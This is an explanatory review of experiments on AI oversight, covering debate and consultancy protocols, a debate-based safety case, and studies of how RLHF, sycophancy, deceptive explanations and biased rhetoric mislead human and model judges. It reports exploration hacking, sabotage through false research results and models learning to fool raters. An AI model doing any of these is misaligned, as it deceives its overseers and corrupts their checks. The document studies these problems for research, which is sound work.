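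Zhang and colleagues included human error in their model of a person reviewing a single AI's answer. In the model, a properly done check exposes a false claim with probability p, and the reviewer does the check properly with probability c, so a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − cp. The reviewer rejects the claim the first time it fails a check and accepts it only after it passes enough checks in a row.

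More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each one also gives the person another chance to reject a true claim by mistake. Suppose the organiser who checks randomly drawn requirements of a conference schedule has 40 to draw from, and one may be broken. If she does each check correctly 99% of the time, she needs 120 random checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Under the model, a good schedule is then guaranteed only a 30% chance of acceptance, even if the AI always supplies the right records. She would do better to check each of the 40 requirements once.

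Random checks do better when each has a high chance of exposing an error. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a reviewer to check an AI's multiplication of two matrices (tables of numbers). She can redo the whole calculation or run five short randomised tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. They want to accept at most 5% of wrong products and reject at most 10% of right ones. They assume she would redo the full calculation properly 93.8% of the time, so a wrong product could get through 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. The five short tests let through at most 3.3% of wrong products and accept at least 91.1% of right ones, so they meet both targets.

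The result depends on how tiring the full calculation is. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed mental load, redoing the calculation led judges to accept at most 3.4% of wrong products and at least 96.6% of right ones, so it also met both targets. Nobody has measured these loads. The model also requires that c hold whatever the AI writes, and an AI trained to please its judges may learn to write in ways that lower c. The paper's simulations used language models on both sides, so they don't show how often people would make mistakes.

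### What a safety case would still need

In a safety case, a developer sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will do no serious harm in a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what one would look like if a developer relied on debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through prover-estimator debate and keeps training it while it works. The case then rests on four claims:

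1. The agent has learned to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well answers correctly almost all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low once it is in use.
4. A small number of errors can't lead to disaster.

The first claim could fail through exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids some strong arguments during training so that training never rewards them. This would undermine any rule that relies on an opponent's silence, because if Bob holds back his best objections, the judge has nothing to find. Buhl and colleagues say nobody currently knows how to rule it out.

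For its second claim, the sketch requires a proof that the debate rules avoid obfuscated arguments. It was written with prover-estimator debate in mind, before the first version of that protocol appeared. The corrected theorem partly provides this proof, but only for stable arguments. The sketch also calls for evidence that the relevant arguments are stable, but leaves that part blank. According to the sketch, instability would make the system less useful but not less safe, because a prover with an unstable argument fails to get her answer accepted. That may still be a problem for a developer who needs an answer.

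The claim also requires that human judges make few systematic errors. Random errors should average out over training, but if judges share a bias, training will teach the debaters to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts. They suggest testing people on questions with known answers, though a judge who does well in mathematics may do badly on questions nobody can verify. Prover-estimator debate also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could again change a word's meaning from one subclaim to the next, as in the dispute over the iceberg.

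Buhl and colleagues conclude that the case is "not strong with current techniques". It also requires all four claims to be true, and someone who was 90% sure of each, given the ones before it, would be only 66% sure of all four. They hope developers could combine it with independent evidence, such as tests of how the system behaves when it has an opportunity to cheat, so that the overall case could survive a flaw in any one part.

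## One-sided answers and explanations that convince but are wrong

Most people who check an AI's answer read one answer and one explanation, then decide whether to believe it, without an opposing debater or debate rules to help them. Several research groups have measured how often such readers accept wrong answers, and in the main experiments the rate was between about 30% and 70%. Finding no errors is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right.

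An argument is persuasive if many readers accept its conclusion after reading it. It is sound if its premises are true and its steps are valid, whether or not anyone believes it. Readers approve some unsound arguments, so a model trained to win their approval can do so by producing more of those. If readers never made mistakes, only sound arguments would persuade them, and the same training would teach the model to be right.

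Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, which is 55% overall. The model could raise this to 60% by getting 60% of the questions right, or by wording its wrong answers so convincingly that raters approve 40% of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally. If the questions are too hard for the model, more convincing wording may be the only way to raise its approval rate.

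*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a related tendency, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user even when the user is wrong. Training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are already overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring answers. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, training will favour agreement even if nobody intends it to.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that a model's approval ratings and its use of misleading language both rose after RLHF. Evaluators then gave more than 80% of its replies the top rating, a 48% increase. On questions about politics, the model used more weasel words (up about 10%) and more empty rhetoric (up 6%). Unverified claims and paltering (creating a false impression with true statements) each rose by about 4%.

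### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to systematically measure how RLHF affects human raters. They trained two small language models with it and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which.

Wen and colleagues had people judge the work of two models, using 250 questions for each task and paying raters more for correct judgements. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The other model wrote programs to solve coding problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and they could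 run it on their own tests.

Collecting human ratings throughout training is expensive, so developers usually train on a cheaper imitation of them. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues used a reward model, a second language model trained to predict what people will approve. They tried one trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. For programming, they found that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem.

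Training raised approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the answers were right. The raters' mistakes increased on both tasks:

| Task | Raters' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
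| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The error rate includes right answers that raters rejected. The false acceptance rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If rejecting a wrong program counts as finding an error in it, the programming raters' detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%. They spent slightly longer on each program after the model's training and wrote slightly more tests, so the drop wasn't due to less effort.

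Before training, the reading model's wrong arguments were often inconsistent, and one began by supporting answer A and ended by supporting B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was easier to believe. The programming model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote before training, but afterwards some passed every test the rater wrote. One rater was certain that a program worked because it passed all four tests the rater ran, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests for that problem.

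Raters tend to spot-check programs with the same few simple cases rather than a random sample, and the model had trained on simple cases. Its programs had also become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow, so raters depended even more on their tests.

Wen and colleagues then trained models with a better reward, which they gave only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. But approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward did not depend on the model's explanations, and raters who found them unconvincing often marked themselves as unsure.

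### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) planned to build on this experiment but found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut the reading passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received no passage, so it could score how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

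They then corrected the version that used general preferences by supplying the full passages, switching to a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Training now raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, its accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as its score rose.

Wen and colleagues' reply appears in a longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and that popular training software often cuts texts short. Chandna and colleagues answered that the original paper mentions neither point.

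The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead people about what they read. It doesn't change the finding that human raters accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the experiment. The two experiments are also compatible if what a model learns depends on what its judge can check. A judge that can't see the passage can reward an answer only for seeming plausible, but once the judge could see it, the model got higher scores by answering correctly.

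The programming result is more reliable. The software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### How far acceptance should have moved the readers

Wen and colleagues studied how training changes a model's answers, while other researchers have studied how well readers cope with the explanations models already give.

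Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false, 20 claims each. The claims came from a collection written to fool readers, and half were false. Some people saw only the claim. Others also saw ten Wikipedia passages, or a short ChatGPT explanation that labeled the claim true or false and gave reasons. ChatGPT labeled 78% of the claims correctly.

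People judged the claims correctly 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanations. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But people who read the explanations were right 87% of the time when ChatGPT was right and only 35% of the time when it was wrong. People with no help were right 49% of the time on those same claims that ChatGPT got wrong.

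These readers accepted 87% of the right explanations and 65% of the wrong ones. Those who agreed with ChatGPT often said that its explanation looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject, which is close to saying that they had found nothing wrong. Their acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 0.87/0.65, or about 1.34. A reader who began at even odds and found nothing wrong should have been only 57% confident that the explanation was right. To justify 90% confidence, readers would have had to accept fewer than one in ten of the wrong explanations.

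A reader who knew that ChatGPT was right 78% of the time should have become 83% confident after finding nothing wrong with its explanation. If she rejected the explanation, there was still a 57% chance that ChatGPT was right. Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 74% for readers who judged for themselves.

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT argue both that a claim was true and that it was false, and showed people both arguments side by side. On claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong, people's accuracy rose from 35% to 56%. On those it got right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because the argument for the wrong side was often convincing too.

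*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes an experiment with 125 people much like the woman with the 40-step derivation. The problems were mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew enough to follow some of an explanation, but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Four of the eight were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

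The last column of this table applies the same update to a reader who starts at even odds and then accepts the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Belief after accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53% |
| An explanation of why it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56% |
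| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59% |

Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations and the full reasoning "persuasive but not informative". That is slightly too harsh, since people who saw them accepted many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones. But no kind of explanation made people's acceptance of an answer good evidence that it was right. Each row is based on only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

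The results were worse for people who said they could not solve the problem. When they accepted an answer after reading a one-sided explanation, the answer was wrong 54% of the time. Participants' feeling that the text had helped them was also unreliable. Those who found the model's full reasoning helpful accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct.

A confident tone can also mislead readers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that language models state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) report in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that about 15% of GPT-4o's answers were wrong when it expressed strong certainty.

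### Explanations written to deceive

The models in those experiments were mistaken, but in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately had a model defend false verdicts. They asked 1,192 people to rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then gave a verdict on each, which was deceptive half the time, and participants could revise their rating. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early language model.

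Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than either deceptive verdicts alone or honest explanations did. Doing well on a test of reflective thinking did not necessarily protect people. But people found an explanation less credible when the verdict didn't follow from it.

One of the paper's examples is mislabeled. Danry and colleagues treat "The black box in a plane is black" as true, and count as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone who believed the "deceptive" explanation was right. Danry and colleagues say that they each independently checked whether the explanations were true. If other items contain similar mistakes, the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations is less reliable than it looks.

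The finding about verdicts that don't follow fits the other experiments. When Si and colleagues' readers correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. ChatGPT called one claim about a judge's death and burial false, then gave details that confirmed it. "The explanation sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim," a reader wrote. Readers can notice an invalid step or a contradiction by comparing sentences, but to notice a false premise they need to know something that isn't on the page. Wen and colleagues' trained model had become more consistent but still invented evidence, so its answers contained fewer of the faults that raters were good at catching.

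In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a language model talk with 3,996 Americans, each about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and instructed it to argue either for or against the theory. They conclude that people are not inherently less susceptible to a misleading AI than to an informative one, although arguing against the theories produced more large changes in belief. The model became much less effective at promoting the theories when they told it to give only accurate information, so much of its power to mislead probably came from false premises that participants could not recognise.

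### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Other experiments have found that explanations can help people reject wrong answers. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations led people to accept fewer of its wrong answers in harder mazes, but made little difference in easy ones. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for being right.

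Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. To check an explanation of a reading comprehension answer, for example, a person has to read the passage, and by then she could have answered the question herself. Many people prefer to accept the answer without checking it.

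This account explains most of the disagreement between the two groups of experiments. Explanations reduced overreliance when following them was an easy way to test the answer. For example, anyone who traces a wrong route through a maze will run into a wall. But when ChatGPT argued for the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, readers couldn't tell from its argument that he ranked fifth. Si and colleagues' participants saw this argument beside an opposing one that gave the right rank, yet it still misled some of them. To find out which was right, a reader would have had to look up the ranking, and would then hardly have needed either argument. The 12 steps that the woman can't follow in the 40-step derivation are like the claim about Torre, because rereading them gives her no new way to test them.

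Supplying the evidence helps only if people can use it easily. Si and colleagues gave one group both ChatGPT's explanation and the ten Wikipedia passages, which totaled nearly 2,000 words. When the explanation was wrong, this group misjudged 57% of the claims, while people who had only the passages misjudged 46%.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. They showed 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, each with a language model's verdict, its certainty and two source documents that people could open with a click. People had five minutes to choose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read one of why the model was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation.

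People used wrong verdicts 39.5% of the time when the verdict was explained, 32.1% when the uncertainty was explained, and 35.5% when neither was. These differences were not statistically significant, and some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing. Across all three groups, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. If a verdict had even odds of being right, someone's decision to use it should therefore have raised that probability to about 67%, a larger increase than in the experiments by Si and by Palod. Part of the improvement may come from letting people with doubts ask for more research instead of having to say that the answer is wrong.

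The documents probably also helped. About 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim, whereas in an earlier experiment with links to outside websites, people clicked on at least one link only 22% to 28% of the time. But participants who had an explanation were less likely to open every document: 55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without one. Several participants noticed when an explanation didn't match its source. Warren and colleagues warn that such mismatches may be harder to notice in longer or more complex documents.

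## Human judges: what an opponent adds

If a judge still finds no errors in an argument after an opponent has attacked it, that should be better evidence for the conclusion than if she had found none by searching alone.

How much an opponent helps a judge depends on the skill of both. Suppose the conclusion is false and the judge would never have found the error alone. She detects it only if the opponent finds it and she accepts the objection. If the opponent finds 90% of errors and she accepts half of the correct objections, she detects 45% of errors, and even a perfect opponent could raise that only to 50%. She may also accept mistaken objections to sound arguments. If she does so 30% of the time, an argument that survives the debate should raise her confidence in its conclusion from 50% to only 56%. If she instead accepts 90% of correct objections and 10% of mistaken ones, her confidence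 should rise to 83%.

In most experiments with human judges, researchers tell one debater to argue for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and both keep objecting until the debate ends. The judge therefore never hears that the opponent has found no flaw, and the results depend on how well judges tell good objections from bad ones as well as on how well debaters find errors.

### Stories that the judge could not read

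In the earliest experiments, opponents did not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one argument for each of two answers to a question about a long story. The arguments did not make them more accurate. For *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group hired professional writers to rebut each argument. Judges could also look at the story for up to five minutes. They were right 73% of the time after reading the arguments, 72% after also reading the rebuttals, and 75% when they saw quotations from the story but no arguments.

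In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judges. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software verified as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

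The gap between debate and consultancy is wider if we count only the cases where the judge accepted the consultant's answer. Dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, the honest ones must have convinced judges about 88% of the time, so the answers judges accepted were right only about 69% of the time. Answers that won a debate were right 84% of the time.

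When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence than people did and argued badly for wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better arguments from a later version by having it write 16 drafts of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were then right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

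Debate had a large advantage over consultancy when the story was hidden from the judge. If a consultant leaves out an awkward passage, the judge can't look for it. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the consultancies that misled a judge, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the passage, and the judge knows the quotation is real. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could look for such passages themselves, so debaters had less to add.

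Khan and colleagues limit their result to debates in which the debaters can show the judge verified evidence. Without it, they write, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right. These experiments therefore mainly show the value of an opponent who supplies missing facts. The woman with the 40-step derivation already has the whole argument in front of her and instead needs someone to find an error in it.

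### Science questions and contested claims

Later experiments used questions about the real world, with no hidden text. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about subjects such as supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and the 3D printing of organs. They collected 507 human judgements in five experiments. Each participant chose the statement they thought was true and gave a confidence level. Participants then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again.

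Among the 92 people who read a debate about the statements they had judged, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started much lower and so had more room to improve, and chance could explain the difference between the two final figures in groups this small. It is more informative to separate people by where they started:

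| | Began right, ended wrong | Began wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |

Consultants corrected wrong answers about as often as debates did, but they also talked many more people out of right ones. In this experiment, the opponent helped mainly by stopping false arguments from persuading people who already had the right answer.

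Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar pattern with claims about COVID-19. GPT-4o argued in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, citing reference sources. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Of the judges who began right, 12% to 20% ended wrong after a debate and 27% to 41% after a consultancy, depending on how confident they had been. The two methods did not differ significantly in how often judges corrected wrong answers.

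Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it 51% of the time after a consultant argued for the wrong one. Overall, judges accepted consultants' claims about 84% of the time when the claims were right and 63% of the time when they were wrong. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.34, the same as for the people who read ChatGPT's explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues. A judge's acceptance therefore justifies raising one's confidence in a consultant's claim from 50% to only 57%. A claim that won a debate deserved about 70% confidence.

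Debate mainly helped people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 15 points higher than with consultancy. For sceptics the difference was under five points and could have been due to chance. Sceptics may have gained less because they were better at resisting consultants who argued for the wrong answer. When a consultant argued against their correct initial answer, 61% of sceptics kept it, compared with 40% of people with mainstream views. But sceptics' overall advantage under consultancy was not statistically significant either.

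The four experiments that compared debate with consultancy and used people or strong models as debaters found very similar differences in judges' accuracy. Each question had two possible answers, so the accuracy percentages also show roughly how far a judge's verdict should move someone who starts at even odds.

| What the judges decided | What debaters could show them | Right after consultancy | Right after debate |
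|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a hidden story, human debaters | Certified quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Questions about a hidden story, AI debaters | Certified quotations | 78% | 88% |
| Claims about COVID-19 | Cited sources | 60% | 70% |
| Statements about science and technology | Only their own assertions | 49% | 58% |

In each case an opponent added about ten points to the judges' accuracy. Overall accuracy varied much more, and it was highest where debaters could settle a dispute with a quotation that the judge could trust. Differences between the judges may also have contributed. Khan and colleagues trained their judges and kept the best 21 of 30, whereas Carro and colleagues recruited people through an online site, each of whom saw a single debate.

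Zhang and colleagues note that debate's advantage was found in experiments where the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, an AI defends the answer it chose itself. That answer may be right much more often, in which case a judge who trusted the AI would do better than these percentages suggest.

### Confidence, panels and model judges

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy rose too. After debates, 74% of judges with a confidence of 75 or more were right, compared with 61% of all judges.

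Confidence was a better guide in the debates about hidden stories. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. But a judge's stated confidence can still be too high. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Rahman and colleagues found overconfidence after both debate and consultancy, though less after debate.

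A judge might also ask whether other people who read the same debate agree with her. Carro and colleagues sorted judges into groups of three after the experiment and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 63% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 46% and 65%. About 59% of the individuals in the experiments they drew on were right after a debate. If three judges of that accuracy made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 63% of the time, about what the simple vote count showed. The language models in Iyengar's study gained less from voting on mathematics because many of them accepted the same wrong answers.

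Discussing a debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% afterwards, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. When the group consisted of one person and two language models, the person's accuracy went from 54% to 57%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Someone who wants a second opinion on an argument may do better to get it before discussing the argument with the other reader.

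Carro and colleagues also had a different group answer one question before the debate and a new question on the same subject after it. Accuracy was 51% on the first question and 58% on the second, which was not significantly better than guessing. It's therefore unclear whether people had learned something general about the subject or only which of two statements to pick.

Model judges gained much less from the debates than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the subject, it was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after. Requiring three copies of the model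 to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy further. But a panel of seven judges drawn from several models improved through discussion, from 58% to 64%.

### When rhetoric sways the judge

A debate also gives the side that is wrong a chance to influence the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much rhetoric can sway the judge. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four kinds of rhetoric designed to exploit a bias in human judgement, and in half of those 64 it was the side accusing the culprit. Each of 369 people read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose a suspect.

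The rhetoric shifted judgements by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards whichever side used it. The estimates for the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone, so the experiment can't show which kinds worked.

Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates on six language models, keeping a debate only if its rhetoric swayed at least one model and pushed none the other way. Rhetoric not selected this way might have less effect. But training an AI to win debates also selects for whatever works on judges, and it could do so much more strongly than this screening did.

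Two opposing arguments evidently left the judges close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall. They named the culprit in about 52% of all debates and about 51% of those without any special rhetoric. The questions were hard by design, since Liu and colleagues chose the innocent suspect whom readers of each story had most often thought guilty. Both debaters also had to keep to the story's facts, so neither could win by exposing an invented one. They disagreed about what the facts meant, which quoting the story can't settle.

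Liu and colleagues report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute this difference to speaking order. But the order was the same in every debate about a given story, and that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The two stories in which it spoke first may just have been easier.

Only 30% of people who read a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side was using the rhetoric. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdict, and people may also be readier to call a side biased once they have decided against it. Of those who noticed, 52% reached the right verdict, compared with 51% of the rest. The accuser of a guilty suspect can use such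 rhetoric too, so a judge who marks a side down for it will sometimes reject the truth.

Some judges explained their choices. Of the eight who cited an inconsistency, two sided with the debater who used the rhetoric, compared with 63% of the rest. Of the 19 who mentioned a flaw in the reasoning, nine sided with that debater, compared with 64% of those who mentioned neither a flaw nor any bias. These results fit the idea that checking an argument's logic protects a reader, but the groups are far too small to establish it, and every judge who cited an inconsistency had read about the same story, which was the one people found easiest.

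Judges who felt sure were no more likely to be right. Those who gave one of the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. Judges who said they knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who said they had little familiarity with them.

### Finding a flaw and recognising one

The detective experiment is weaker evidence than it seems on whether people recognise a flaw when an opponent points it out. Liu and colleagues made each manipulated debate by rewriting one side's speeches and leaving the other side's unchanged. The opponent was therefore still answering the original speeches and could not point out anything new in the rewritten ones. Judges had to notice the bad reasoning themselves, much as they would in a consultancy.

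One of the stories does show people overlooking a good clue. A diamond necklace had gone missing, and marks in a carpet helped to identify the culprit. Of the judges who explained their choice by physical evidence, 29 of 34 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave another reason. Many of those 16 thought a colonel could have hidden the necklace in the large pockets of his baggy suit. They had the same evidence about the marks but found the pockets more convincing.

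Michael and colleagues give the best evidence on where debates go wrong, because they read the roughly two dozen debates in which judges chose the wrong answer. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Some debates had both problems. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other.

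In Khan and colleagues' debates too, the most common cause of a wrong verdict was a weak argument from the side that was right, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. More skilled debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, although the side that is wrong would also become more skilled. The judge's own lapses are harder to prevent, because a better opponent can repeat or clarify a point but can't make her see that it is decisive. Even a very skilled opponent may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

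It's also uncertain how much of debate's benefit comes from pointing out flaws. In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for the other answer and also hears each side reply to the other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a way to separate these two differences, called double consultancy, in which a judge reads a case for each answer but no replies. The researchers who introduced it found it the strongest alternative to debate that they tried. In the experiments by Parrish and colleagues, replies added nothing to the opening arguments. Much of the ten-point gain may therefore come from learning that there is a respectable case for another answer. A reader can learn this without a debate by asking a model to argue for the opposite conclusion, though in the experiment by Si and colleagues, this also led people to reject more of the correct conclusions.

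Whether a reply helps the woman with the 40 steps would depend on what she has to judge. If a critic says that step 31 fails when x is 2, she can put 2 into the equation and check, even if she couldn't have found the error herself. If the critic says that the theorem in step 31 doesn't apply to functions of this kind, and the first AI says that it does, she can't test either claim. She is then in the position of Goldman's novice with two disagreeing experts, and she knows only that somebody disputes the step.

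A judge could learn more from an opponent that was free to agree. Khan and colleagues found that models that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded, and they changed the instructions to make this rarer, since a debate needs two sides. The 2018 proposal, by contrast, let a debater resign when it had nothing more to say. If an opponent can find errors and would gain by reporting one, its concession gives the judge a reason to trust the conclusion, and that reason doesn't depend on her ability to judge objections. An opponent that objects whether or not there is a flaw gives her no such reason.

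## Model judges: when a critic helps and what training does

Language-model judges cost far less than human judges, so researchers can run thousands of debates, let the opponent agree when it finds nothing wrong, and train a model on the verdicts.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a large comparison of this kind at Google DeepMind, with nine sets of questions and about five million model calls. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. For some questions, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, as in the experiments with hidden stories. For others, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable, much like the woman with the 40 steps.

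Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was hardly better than having the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate, and the gain for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been due to chance. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did better alone, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspected that these models had little practice at judging debates, because developers mostly train and test them on answering questions directly.

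### Letting the consultant choose its answer

In that comparison, as in the experiments with people, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) objected that this makes consultancy too easy to beat, because it is like a one-round debate with one side removed at random and so will nearly always do worse than a debate. Roger proposed comparing debate with open consultancy instead.

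In Roger's version, the AI picks an answer and argues for it, and its reward depends on how likely the judge thinks the answer is to be right. After training, the user takes the AI's answer. Even an AI that would rather mislead people earns the most reward by choosing the right answer, as long as the best argument for that answer convinces the judge more than the best argument for a wrong one.

Roger gives the example of a judge who reads only Spanish. The AI has to support its answer with quotations from a large collection of texts, few of them in Spanish, and it doesn't know about the judge's limitation. In a debate, the judge usually understands neither side and has to guess. But an AI that chooses its own answer does best to choose the right one every time, in case the judge understands the quotation.

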